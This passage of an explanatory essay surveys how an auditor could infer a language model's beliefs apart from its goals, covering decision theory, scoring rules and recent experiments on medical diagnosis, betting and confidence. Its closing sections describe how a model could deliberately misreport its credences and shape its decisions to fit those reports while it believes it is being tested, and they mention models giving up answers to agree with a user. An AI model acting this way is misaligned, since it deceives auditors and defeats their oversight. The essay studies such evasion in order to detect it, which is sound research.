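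One reader of Armstrong's post objects that dividing an agent into modules often makes it simpler to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, for example, the simplest explanation of their new behaviour is that each still wants to score but the net it is attacking is now at the other end. Armstrong replies that this division seems simple to us because we already have a theory of how minds work, and that it may not be simple for a program without one. Another reader suggests that preferences may be something onlookers calculate from the agent's algorithm rather than part of the algorithm itself. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent.

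An observer can do better by making assumptions about beliefs and preferences. Armstrong suggests assuming that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs when new observations arrive. Suppose a program multiplies 0.05 by −10 to decide whether to test a patient. If the first number changes whenever the patient's notes change, and the second has stayed the same since training, it is reasonable to call the first a credence and the second a utility. An engineer who traces a number back to the medical records therefore has good evidence that it represents a belief. He is relying on an assumption about beliefs that isn't in the code, though few people would dispute it.

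### Normative assumptions

Because people often agree about what others want and believe, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare inferring a reward function from behaviour alone to deriving an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume argued is impossible without a further premise. In his later post, Armstrong prefers "structural assumptions", because they can concern beliefs as well as values. One example is the assumption that a red face and shouting indicate anger.

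He is unsure how many of these assumptions an observer would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few would be enough for a program to sort a human brain into plausible modules. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples wouldn't be enough to separate them.

Many of the assumptions that work for people, such as those that rely on a reddening face, don't apply to the hospital's assistant. The auditor can reasonably assume that the assistant isn't trying to make its patients ill and always failing, because training would have had to produce a terrible goal and a terrible planner that cancelled each other out in every case. An assumption that excludes C, which has a good goal, a sensible credence and one bias, is harder to find.

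## Assumptions that separate belief from desire

Philosophers and economists have had ways of measuring people's credences for a century. Because the same choices can fit different beliefs, these methods rely on assumptions that go beyond the choices. The classical methods all assume that the agent follows the expected-utility rule, so they would misread assistant C, whose bias hides its credence. Each also assumes something about what the agent wants, and the auditor has to decide whether he can assume the same of the hospital's assistant.

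### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) begins with propositions whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent, which Ramsey calls *ethically neutral*. A proposition is ethically neutral if the agent always values two complete ways the world might be equally when they differ only in whether the proposition is true. The term has nothing to do with morality. For example, "the coin landed heads" is ethically neutral for a woman if she would enjoy a trip to Rome just as much whether the coin landed heads or tails, and the same is true of everything else she wants or dreads.

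Suppose she would rather go to Rome than to Oslo. An observer offers her a choice between two gambles. One sends her to Rome if the coin lands heads and to Oslo if it lands tails, and the other swaps the destinations. If she thought heads more likely she would take the first gamble, and if she thought tails more likely she would take the second. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads must be one half. To see this, let $x$ be her credence in heads, and let $R$ and $O$ be the utilities of the two trips. Indifference means that

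$$xR+(1-x)O=xO+(1-x)R$$

which simplifies to $(2x-1)(R-O)=0$. Since she prefers Rome, $R-O$ isn't zero, so $x$ is one half. The observer doesn't have to know how much she prefers Rome. But if she didn't care where she went, she would be indifferent between the gambles whatever she thought about the coin.

The observer can now use the coin to measure her utilities. If she is indifferent between going to Oslo for certain and tossing the coin for Rome or staying at home, Oslo's utility must be halfway between the other two. Setting home at 0 and Rome at 1 puts Oslo at 0.5. The observer can then use more tosses to find something halfway between Oslo and home, and so on, until there is a scale.

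The scale then gives her credences in other propositions. Suppose she is indifferent between having $\alpha$ for certain and a gamble that gives her $\beta$ if the next card is a club and $\gamma$ if it isn't. Her credence that the card is a club is

$$P(\text{club})=\frac{u(\alpha)-u(\gamma)}{u(\beta)-u(\gamma)}$$

If the gamble is between Rome and home, and she is indifferent between taking it and a weekend in Bath worth 0.25, her credence is 0.25.

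The assistant's credence that the patient is ill is harder to measure because the assistant presumably cares whether she is ill. The auditor would have to measure the utilities of outcomes that include the illness, such as "the patient is ill and nobody tests her". These utilities would distinguish assistants A and B. Leaving an ill patient untested is worth −10 to A and −1 to B, while testing a healthy patient is worth −1 to A and −1.9 to B. So A would rather have a healthy patient tested than an ill one go untested, and B has the opposite preference. The auditor could use gambles on the coin to measure how strong each assistant's preference is, and then work out its credence from its ordinary decisions.

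But neither assistant ever faces this choice, because an assistant can decide whether to test a patient but not whether she is ill. The auditor could only ask each assistant which outcome it would prefer. Baccelli (2015) argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must rely on preferences that extend beyond choices. He doesn't think Ramsey's approach escapes the problem. If it describes outcomes so fully that no outcome could occur in two different states, the problem can't be stated within it. Otherwise, it faces the problem like any other approach.

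Ramsey's system also requires at least one ethically neutral proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity doesn't in itself matter to the agent. Critics have often questioned this notion, according to Elliott (2017) in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*. A woman who always called heads as a child might be slightly pleased to see a coin land heads even with nothing at stake. Elliott offers a representation theorem that doesn't require any ethically neutral propositions.

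### Prizes worth the same in every state

Savage's method, which the statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann simplified in 1963, relies on *state-independence*, the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever the state of the world. For example, a dollar might be worth the same to a doctor whether his patient is healthy or ill. If he would then rather win the dollar if she is healthy than if she is ill, he must think she is more likely to be healthy than ill.

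Two of Savage's conditions on preferences partly test this assumption. Roughly, one requires that an agent who prefers one prize to another still prefers it given any event that makes a difference to his choices. The other requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events he would rather bet on.

Baccelli tests these conditions on an example from Aumann's letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. His actual credence is 0.5.

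In one version, Mr Smith would become more cautious about money if she died. A prize of $x$ dollars is worth $x$ to him if she lives but only $\sqrt{x}$ if she dies. He thinks her death is 50% likely. He can bet that she will die, or that she will survive *and* an unrelated event will happen, a combination he thinks is 10% likely. If the prize is 100 dollars, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on her survival is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on her survival. If the prize is 9 dollars, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death. The observer can tell that something is wrong because the size of the prize changes which bet he prefers.

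In another version, every dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. His bets would then meet all of Savage's conditions, but the observer would conclude that he thinks her survival twice as likely as her death. So the conditions rule out some failures of state-independence but not others.

The failures can be large. Baccelli also imagines asking an expert on a foreign country who will win its election. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she loathes him so much that money would mean nothing to her if he did, so she sees no point in betting on him. An observer who relied on her bets would conclude that she was sure he would lose.

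Anscombe and Aumann make the assumption easier to see by using two kinds of gamble, a roulette wheel with known chances and a horse race with unknown chances. An observer can offer spins of the wheel as prizes for bets on the race and use the known chances, much as Ramsey uses the coin, to measure how much the agent cares about each prize if a given horse wins. But this measures only the product of credence and utility, which is all that the third program in our earlier example stored. Anscombe and Aumann separate the two by assuming that each prize has the same utility whichever horse wins, so any difference between the products must come from the credences. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that separating them this way makes the theory substantially less general.

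Baccelli adds that choices alone could never show the assumption to be true, so the auditor would need some other reason to believe it.

### Davidson's unified theory

Ramsey and Savage also assume that the observer knows what the options mean to the agent. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, tries to do without this assumption. With his "unified theory", first published in 1980, he aims to discover what someone means, believes and wants at the same time.

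The interpreter starts with evidence about which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. For example, an interpreter who doesn't know what either sentence means might notice that Kurt would rather "Es regnet" were true than "Es schneit". His preference depends on what he takes the sentences to mean, how much he would like what they describe, and what else he thinks would be true if they were. The evidence therefore reflects meaning, desire and belief together, but the interpreter can collect it before she knows any of them.

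She can't use Ramsey's gambles at this stage, because she would have to understand much of Kurt's language to tell that a sentence offered one. Jeffrey's theory suits her better because it needs only sentences and the words that combine them, such as "and", "or" and "not".

The interpreter starts by looking for an expression that means "not both". If she joins a sentence to itself with it, she gets the sentence's negation, because "not both: it is raining and it is raining" means that it isn't raining. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of something bound to be true is an average of the desirabilities of any sentence and its negation. So if it would be good news that it is raining, it can't also be good news that it isn't. Davidson turns this into a test that uses only Kurt's preferences. Once the interpreter has found "not both", she can use it to define "and", "or" and "not".

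She can now work out Kurt's credences. If we give anything bound to be true a desirability of 0, his credence in a sentence $s$ is

$$P(s)=\frac{V(\text{not }s)}{V(\text{not }s)-V(s)}$$

In our earlier example, the patient being ill has desirability −4 and her being healthy has desirability 1, so the credence that she is ill is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The formula relies on the idea that the less likely people think a piece of good news is, the less disappointed they are to learn it is false. Suppose a woman would be equally pleased to win a raffle and to get a promotion. If missing the promotion would disappoint her more than losing the raffle, she must think the promotion is more likely. An observer could learn this from the order of her preferences, without knowing why she wants either.

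The last step is to work out what Kurt's sentences mean. Davidson suggests looking at what causes Kurt's credences to change. If Kurt regularly gives a high credence to some sentence when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter can guess that it means "The coffee is ready." She can interpret sentences about less observable things by noticing what Kurt treats as evidence for them.

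The theory assumes that Kurt's preferences have the structure Jeffrey's theory requires, but not that he wants anything in particular. Even with that structure, his preferences fix his credences only within limits. Davidson accepts this and compares it to an interpreter's freedom to change the meanings she attributes to a speaker if she also changes the beliefs she attributes to him. Rabinowicz's *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* quotes a later passage in which Davidson also tells the interpreter to attribute needs and values that she shares, or can imagine sharing if she had the speaker's history. This may be reasonable for Kurt, but it is a large assumption about a language model.

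Rabinowicz raises two further problems. The first is that the test for "not both" isn't strict enough, because an expression meaning "it is improbable that both" might also pass it. He thinks the interpreter could deal with this by trying out a candidate and seeing whether the rest of her interpretation makes sense. The second, more serious problem is that the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory requires more propositions than any language has sentences, so Davidson can't simply replace propositions with sentences. An approximate version of the theorem might be enough for Davidson, but Rabinowicz points out that proving one would not be trivial.

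### Paying for accurate reports

A more direct method is to ask for a probability and reward accuracy. A *scoring rule* sets the reward or penalty based on the reported probability and what happens. It is *proper* if agents who care only about their score expect to do best by reporting their real credences.

The squared-error rule is proper. Suppose the assistant reports a probability $r$ that the patient is ill. It loses $(1-r)^2$ points if she is ill and $r^2$ points if she isn't. If its credence is $p$, its expected loss is

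$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The assistant's report doesn't affect $p(1-p)$, and $(r-p)^2$ is smallest when $r=p$, so the assistant minimizes its expected loss by reporting its credence. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 expects to lose 0.24 points if it reports 0.6 and 0.33 if it reports 0.9.

Under some reasonable-looking scoring rules, an assistant does not minimize its expected loss by reporting its actual credence. Suppose its credence that a patient is ill is $p$, and it reports a probability of $r$. If it loses $1-r$ points when the patient is ill and $r$ points when she isn't, its expected loss is $p+r(1-2p)$. With a credence of 0.6, it does best to report 1 rather than 0.6.

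Now suppose the assistant also cares about the report itself. Perhaps doctors order more tests when it reports a higher number, and it wants to spare patients the needle. Let each unit of the number it reports cost it $k$ points, so that reporting $r$ costs it $kr$. Its total expected loss is then

$$(r-p)^2+p(1-p)+kr$$

The slope of this with respect to $r$ is $2(r-p)+k$, which is zero when

$$r=p-\frac{k}{2}$$

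This is the best report if it lies between 0 and 1. With $p=0.6$ and $k=0.4$, the assistant reports 0.4, so the doctors will think it believes the patient is probably healthy when it actually believes she is probably ill.

A report of 0.4 also fits an assistant with a credence of 0.4 and no interest in the report, or one with a credence of 0.3 that likes to raise the alarm ($k=-0.2$). The auditor can recover the credence only if he knows $k$. If the assistant reports 0, he can infer only that its credence is at most $k/2$, even if he knows $k$.

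He might try to measure $k$ by doubling every penalty. The best report then becomes $p-k/4$, so the assistant in our example should raise its report from 0.4 to 0.5. Doubling the second report and subtracting the first gives its credence, 0.6. But this works only if doubling the penalties doubles how much the assistant cares about them and leaves its interest in the report unchanged.

The rule also fails if the points themselves are worth different amounts in different states. Assistant B valued a dollar 19 times as much if the patient was healthy as if she was ill. If it values points in the same way, its best report is

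$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 19}=0.05$$

although its credence is 0.5. It has no interest in misleading anyone, and it isn't making a mistake. Baccelli notes that even attitudes to risk cause difficulties for standard scoring rules. A person who dislikes risk will tend to report a number closer to 0.5 than their credence, because this makes the two possible losses more equal.

### Which assumptions hold for an AI

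An observer usually knows roughly what an animal or a person wants, which makes it easier to choose a prize. Experimenters who use scoring rules on people typically assume that their subjects prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a language model, and hard to offer a model credible incentives in a simulation.

The hospital may have instructed its assistant to do what is best for patients, and training may have rewarded it for answers that doctors liked. It might pursue either goal or neither. If the auditor promises it points for accuracy, it may try to earn them, or it may ignore them and give whatever number it expects the doctor to find reassuring.

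Developers could instead use the scoring rule in training, which adjusts the network to reduce the penalty whether or not the model has any desire for a good score. This may well produce accurate reports, but the network could still use a different estimate when deciding whether to order a test.

Ramsey's assumption is easier to accept, since it is hard to see why training would make a medical assistant care how a coin lands. The auditor still has to check that the assistant is weighing the gambles at all. Suppose it always picks the option it reads first. If he offers Ramsey's two gambles in both orders, it will choose each once, and he may conclude that it is indifferent and has a credence of one half in heads. He would get the same result if he replaced "the coin will land heads" with "the sun will rise tomorrow".

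State-independence is most plausible for questions that have nothing to do with the agent's goals. The assistant probably values a prize equally whether or not the Danube is longer than the Rhine, but it may value the prize differently if its patient is ill. But many beliefs that matter for safety are about things a model might care about. For instance, developers may want to know whether a model thinks anyone is monitoring it, and a model with goals they would object to could care a lot about whether anyone is.

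Davidson's method allows for unfamiliar goals, but the auditor needs to know which sentences the assistant would rather have true. Rabinowicz points out that Davidson doesn't discuss how to find this out. The auditor could ask the assistant, but its goals might shape its answers. Davidson thinks a mistaken way of detecting preferences would be noticeable because it would produce unintelligible results. That may be true of random errors, but if the assistant is consistently playing a character, its answers might give an intelligible set of beliefs and desires that belong to the character and don't explain what the assistant does.

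How much the auditor needs to know about the assistant's goals therefore depends on how he tries to find its credence. To infer the credence from the assistant's decision about the test, he needs to know how much it values every result of testing or not testing, in both states. If he instead uses a scoring rule, and knows that points are worth the same to the assistant in both states, he only needs to find out its stake in the number it reports.

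The auditor needs to know least about the assistant's goals when the assistant doesn't care about the matter in question. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences fix its credence in anything it is completely indifferent to, whatever its other goals are. The auditor might therefore ask about an old case with the same notes as the present patient's. The assistant may have no stake in whether a patient who left the hospital ten years ago had the disease. But it would also have to believe that the case was closed and that nobody would use its answer to treat someone else, and the auditor would need a way to establish that it believed this.

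## Testing reported beliefs while leaving the goals open

An auditor who can't establish what the assistant wants can still ask whether the probability it reports could be the credence behind its decisions under some set of goals. Yamin and colleagues worked out how to test this without choosing a utility function for the model. If the reported probability passes, the auditor has some justification for attributing that credence to the model while leaving its goals unspecified, which is what independence in the sense of commitment requires.

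### Two conditions on a report

The auditor needs a set of past patients whose diagnoses he knows. For each one, he asks the assistant in one conversation how likely the disease is, and in a separate conversation what it would do. Separating the conversations prevents the assistant's answer about likelihood from influencing its decision, as can happen when experimenters ask people for their beliefs. He then checks the reports and decisions against two conditions.

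*Sufficiency* requires the report to contain everything that the assistant's decisions reveal about who is ill. Suppose the assistant reports 0.2 for 100 patients, 20 of whom turn out to be ill, and orders the test for 30 of the 100. If its decisions depend only on that number and on chance, the 30 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 70, so about 6 of them should have the disease. If 15 of them have it, the assistant was picking out ill patients by means of something that its report left out. In symbols, let $a$ be the action, $p$ the report, and $\theta$ the patient's condition, which is 1 if she is ill and 0 if she isn't. Sufficiency is then

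$$\Pr(a\mid p,\theta)=\Pr(a\mid p)$$

Sufficiency doesn't require the report to be accurate. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, a report of 0.2 would be badly wrong, but sufficiency would still hold as long as about 15 of the 30 patients the assistant tested were ill.

*Cyclic monotonicity* requires the assistant's choices to shift in a consistent direction as its report rises. With two actions, this just means that one of them never becomes less common as the report goes up. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, however, a model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and a sensible model might defer most often when its report is in the middle. The condition therefore combines the actions. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the assistant takes action $a$ when it reports $p$, and let $d_a$ be the utility of that action if the patient is ill minus its utility if she is healthy. Then for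 any two reports with $p<p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\le\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

For example, let $d_a$ be 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. When the report is low, the assistant rules the disease out 80% of the time and defers 20% of the time, for a total of 0.1. When the report is middling, it rules the disease out 30% of the time, defers 50% and diagnoses 20%, for a total of 0.45. When the report is high, it defers 20% of the time and diagnoses 80%, for a total of 0.9. Deferral becomes more common and then less common, but the total keeps rising.

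A program searches for values of $d_a$, not all equal, that keep the total from falling, so the auditor doesn't have to supply them. The assistant fails only if no such values exist, which is how the test leaves the assistant's goals open.

Yamin and colleagues derive both conditions from a model of a nearly rational agent, which they call a perturbed utility maximiser. The agent chooses how often to take each action so as to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies. The penalty can represent, for instance, random slips or a reluctance to depart from some default behaviour. Such an agent satisfies sufficiency because the patient's notes affect its expected utilities only through its credence, so any variation in its choices at a fixed credence is due to chance.

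They also show that sufficiency holds for agents who distort probabilities before acting on them. So assistant C, which divides the odds of disease by 19 before it decides, would pass if it reported its credence honestly. Its bias changes the probability it acts on but adds no other information about the patient.

Their Proposition 5 states that a set of reports meets both conditions if and only if some nearly rational agent could hold the reported numbers as its credences and produce the same pattern of reports, choices and outcomes. An auditor who has only these data therefore can't devise a stricter test without assuming more about the assistant's goals or reasoning.

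Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that picks both its report and its action at random satisfies sufficiency, so sufficiency alone isn't enough. This agent also satisfies cyclic monotonicity, read literally, because its choices don't shift with its report and so can't shift in the wrong direction. The auditor should therefore look for choices that respond to the report, a stricter result that Yamin and colleagues record separately.

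### Results on medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues tested four model settings on four diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each case. The heart disease and diabetes tasks drew on real records. The other two tasks, on fever and crying in small children, drew on probability models built by a pediatrician.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed strict sufficiency. To see how much the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical program to predict from the report alone who was ill, and another to predict it from both the report and the action.

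| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the action | 95% interval | Tasks, out of four, with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 |

The failures are mostly small. The interval for the improvement lies wholly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, so in the other 8 the action might add nothing useful to the prediction. Averaged across the models, adding the action reduced the error by 16% for heart disease but by only 2% for fever.

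Yamin and colleagues also tried adjusting the reported numbers to match how often such patients were really ill, but this didn't restore sufficiency. Such an adjustment can correct a model that is generally too confident, but it can't add information that the report never contained.

The results on monotonicity were better. Choices shifted strictly in one direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the evidence was consistent with choices that didn't shift, and Llama 4 Scout violated monotonicity on the fever task. No model showed strict monotonicity on diabetes.

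Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. Three of the four models' reports changed about as much as they did when the same question was asked again. Llama 4 Scout's reports moved by about 0.22, more than twice their usual variation. For that model, the auditor would have two numbers for each patient and would need some other reason to think that either was the model's credence.

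### What the test still assumes about goals

The test allows any utility function that depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and not on the patient's notes. Without this restriction every assistant would pass, because we could say that it values whatever it does with a patient who has exactly those notes, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy assistant. It would then need no credence about the disease.

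The restriction can lead the auditor to reject an honest report. Suppose the assistant especially dislikes testing frail patients and also underrates how often they have the disease. Among patients for whom it honestly reports a 0.2 probability of disease, it leaves the frail ones untested, and they turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions therefore carry information about who is ill that its reports lack, so it fails sufficiency although it hid nothing. Yamin and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that no observation could distinguish preferences that vary with the evidence in this way from beliefs, so they choose to count the difference as part of the agent's belief.

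The auditor could avoid the problem by testing the frail and the robust patients separately, because the assistant's utilities would be the same within each group. But he would first have to suspect that frailty mattered to the assistant, which is a fact about its goals.

A report that passes may still have the wrong numbers. Assistants A and B make the same choices about every patient, although B's odds of disease are always 19 times A's. If the hospital's assistant makes those choices, it meets both conditions whether it reports A's credences or B's. When there are only two possible states, replacing the reports with other numbers doesn't affect either condition, as long as the higher of any two reports stays higher. Passing is therefore evidence that the assistant's reports put the patients in the right order and leave nothing out, but not that a report of 0.05 means a credence of 0.05.

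So the auditor can't conclude that the assistant's credence is 0.05 whatever its goals are, because with B's goals the same choices would require a credence of 0.5. He can say that its credence is 0.05 without saying what it wants, but that rules out B's goals unless he thinks the assistant also has a bias that accounts for the difference.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues compare one report with one kind of decision. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out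 who among them is secretly a werewolf.

Three of the questions were about probabilities, such as the probability that the patient had kidney disease. The other 13 called for decisions, and 12 of these came in matched sets. For example, in one question the model was supposed to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model could take a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if she wasn't. Someone who cares only about the stated payoffs should say yes to all three if their credence that the patient is ill is above 20% and no if it is below.

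Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no question $j$, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ above zero. The hidden number varies from case to case, while $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ stay the same for every case. Together they fix how high $z$ must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no. The model's goals therefore haven't disappeared from the analysis. They help to determine this threshold, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from the answers instead of assuming it.

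They estimated the thresholds on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood questions alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success mainly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case didn't improve the predictions, which is some evidence that nothing besides $z$, such as a concern for particular patients, was changing the answers from case to case.

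A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the above-chance concordance that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring $z$ from every answer except the one they were predicting. An auditor who can ask a strong model only one question would do well to ask for a probability.

High concordance could also arise if $z$ measured something vaguer than belief, such as how alarming the patient's notes sound, since alarm might raise both the reported probability and the model's readiness to recommend screening. But we wouldn't expect alarm to combine with stated payoffs in the way a credence should. Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds for three models. In the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, the estimated thresholds were close to the ones the instructions implied, however the question was framed.

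Weaker models showed framing effects, often needing a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities, and so turn the same underlying state into different numbers for different questions. They add that caution about bets could be a kind of risk aversion. If so, the difference comes from the model's goals, and its belief may be the same in both cases.

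The matched questions also give the auditor some evidence about the scale of the credence, which Yamin and colleagues' test leaves open. Assistant B values points 19 times as much if the patient is healthy as if she is ill. Suppose a bet wins 19 points if she is ill and loses one if she is healthy. The stated payoffs imply accepting it when the credence that she is ill is above 0.05, but a B that reported its credences honestly would accept only when its report was above 0.5. A model whose thresholds match the stated payoffs therefore isn't behaving like an honest B. But this reasoning works only if the model has adopted the payoffs it was given, which is again an assumption about its goals.

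### Why two conversations may disagree

Smolin and Wilder also examined how much a model's belief depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. For 30 cases in each area, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely something was, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from one piece still helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than evidence from the same piece. This bears on the dispute over which entity has the beliefs, because the beliefs in separate conversations with one model seem to start out similar and then diverge.

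It also suggests an innocent explanation for some of the failures of sufficiency. Yamin and colleagues took the report from one conversation and the decision from another. If a model reasons afresh each time, its decision can add information that its report lacks, even if the report held nothing back, just as a second doctor's opinion can add to an honest first one. The models did give varying reports when asked the same question again, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

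Smolin and Wilder's check on sufficiency fits this explanation. They estimated the belief from all 16 answers, which should average out much of the variation between conversations. For highly capable models, the decisions then contained little information about the outcome beyond the estimated belief, less than 5% on their relative measure. Their models and tasks differed from those of Yamin and colleagues, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

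### Experiments that assign a goal

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between what models report and what they do. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events that were still undecided. They then showed each model a market price and told it to bet to maximise a stated utility function. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market puts it at 60% and against it if the market puts it at 80%. The models bet on the side implied by their stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and several strong ones bet on the opposite side more often than not.

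When Pal and colleagues switched the utility function from the amount of money to its logarithm, which doesn't change which side is better to bet on, the directions of the bets under the two functions had a correlation of around 90%. So something fairly stable guided the bets, but it wasn't the stated confidence combined with the assigned goal.

The stated confidence may not have been the model's real credence. Alternatively, the model may have been pursuing a different goal, or misunderstood how to pursue the one it had. If it backed whichever outcome it thought more likely and used the price only to break ties, it would often bet on the wrong side even though it had reported its credence accurately. Pal and colleagues had first checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but this doesn't rule out the mistake. Neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so a model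 making this mistake would use the price and still bet sensibly.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. Models sometimes gave up answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. Here too, a model with the goal of agreeing with the user could give up an answer without losing any confidence in it.

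*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty, models still answered questions that their stated confidence should have led them to decline, even though that confidence was informative. This looks irrational for an agent that wants to avoid the penalty, but it makes sense for one that strongly prefers to answer, and such an agent's reports may still measure its beliefs well. *BAS*, a way of scoring models' confidence, also assumes an explicit utility for answering or abstaining, so a poor score could have the same two causes.

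If a model fails Pal and colleagues' betting test, the fault may lie in its report or in how it pursued the assigned goal. Failing Yamin and colleagues' test means that no goals permitted by their restriction can reconcile the model's report with its choices. This difference doesn't fully explain why Pal and colleagues found larger gaps, since Smolin and Wilder also assigned payoffs in most of their questions and found that strong models came close to following them. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were newer, and their bets didn't involve a market price. Either difference might help explain the smaller gaps.

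Kumaran (2026) raises a different worry in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He had models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. He argues that the reported confidence follows the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the chance that the answer is correct. Such a report could still pass Yamin and colleagues' test. If the medical assistant reported how inclined it was to order a test, the number would rise with its credence in the disease and would predict its decisions very well. But the number would also depend on how much the assistant minded testing.

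### Whether the reports obey the rules of probability

A test that only compares a model's reports with one another doesn't need to mention goals. For example, if an assistant gives a patient a 0.3 chance of being ill if she smokes, a 0.1 chance if she doesn't, and a 0.5 chance of smoking, it should give her a 0.2 chance of being ill overall.

Models often break such rules. Yamin and colleagues found that the models they tested usually missed the required average by much more than a statistical program trained on the real data did. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure similar inconsistencies among models' probabilistic beliefs. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models updated their credences more consistently with the theorem, although it tested only models trained solely to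 predict text.

Some of the inconsistency may come from comparing separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often violate basic rules, such as the rule that a broader claim can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes. Within a single conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. This could be because beliefs differ somewhat from one conversation to the next, or because a model just makes its later answers agree with the earlier ones it can see.

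People break the rules of probability too, so a model whose reports are incoherent may still have beliefs. Coherent reports may also have no connection with what the model does. For example, a program could recite consistent probabilities from a textbook and then order tests by some other method. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well at matching reports to decisions didn't necessarily do well at keeping their probabilities consistent, so the auditor can't substitute one result for the other.

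### Reports that mislead on purpose

Yamin and colleagues warn that their test wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. The test can still catch some lies. Suppose the assistant thinks that half of the smokers it sees are ill, but reports 0.1 for them to avoid alarming anyone, and still orders tests for them because it thinks they need testing. Among the patients for whom it reports 0.1, those it tests will be ill more often than those it doesn't, so it will fail sufficiency. The test detects this lie because the assistant lies about only some patients and still bases its decisions on what it actually believes.

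A lie that shifts every report in the same way is much harder to catch. In an earlier example, an assistant that wanted to spare patients the needle did best by reporting 0.2 less than its credence. Its reports would be wrong for every patient, but they would rank the patients correctly and leave nothing out, so the assistant could pass. The auditor could catch it only at the bottom of the scale. Because the assistant can't report less than 0, it would report 0 both for a patient it was almost sure was healthy and for one it gave a 0.18 chance of being ill. If it then tested only the second kind of patient, the auditor would notice that it was acting on a difference its reports left out.

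An assistant could avoid even this by making its decisions fit its false reports. It might report 0 for both kinds of patient and test neither for as long as it thought the auditor was watching. It wouldn't need to pass messages between the conversations, since it could follow the same policy in both. Some honest, nearly rational agent could then have produced the same reports and decisions, so by Proposition 5 the auditor couldn't tell the assistant from that agent using those data alone. He would have to look at decisions the assistant made when it didn't think anyone was testing it, or at the activity inside its network.

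## Reading beliefs from internal states

An assistant that makes its decisions fit its false reports can pass any test that only compares the two. But if it estimates the probability of the disease while deciding, its real estimate should be somewhere in its network. The auditor could look for it there, without trusting the report or inferring the estimate from the decision. He can record every number the network computes, change one of them, and rerun the conversation from the start, which nobody can do with a person.

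### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. A truth probe is trained to detect whether the network represents a statement as true.

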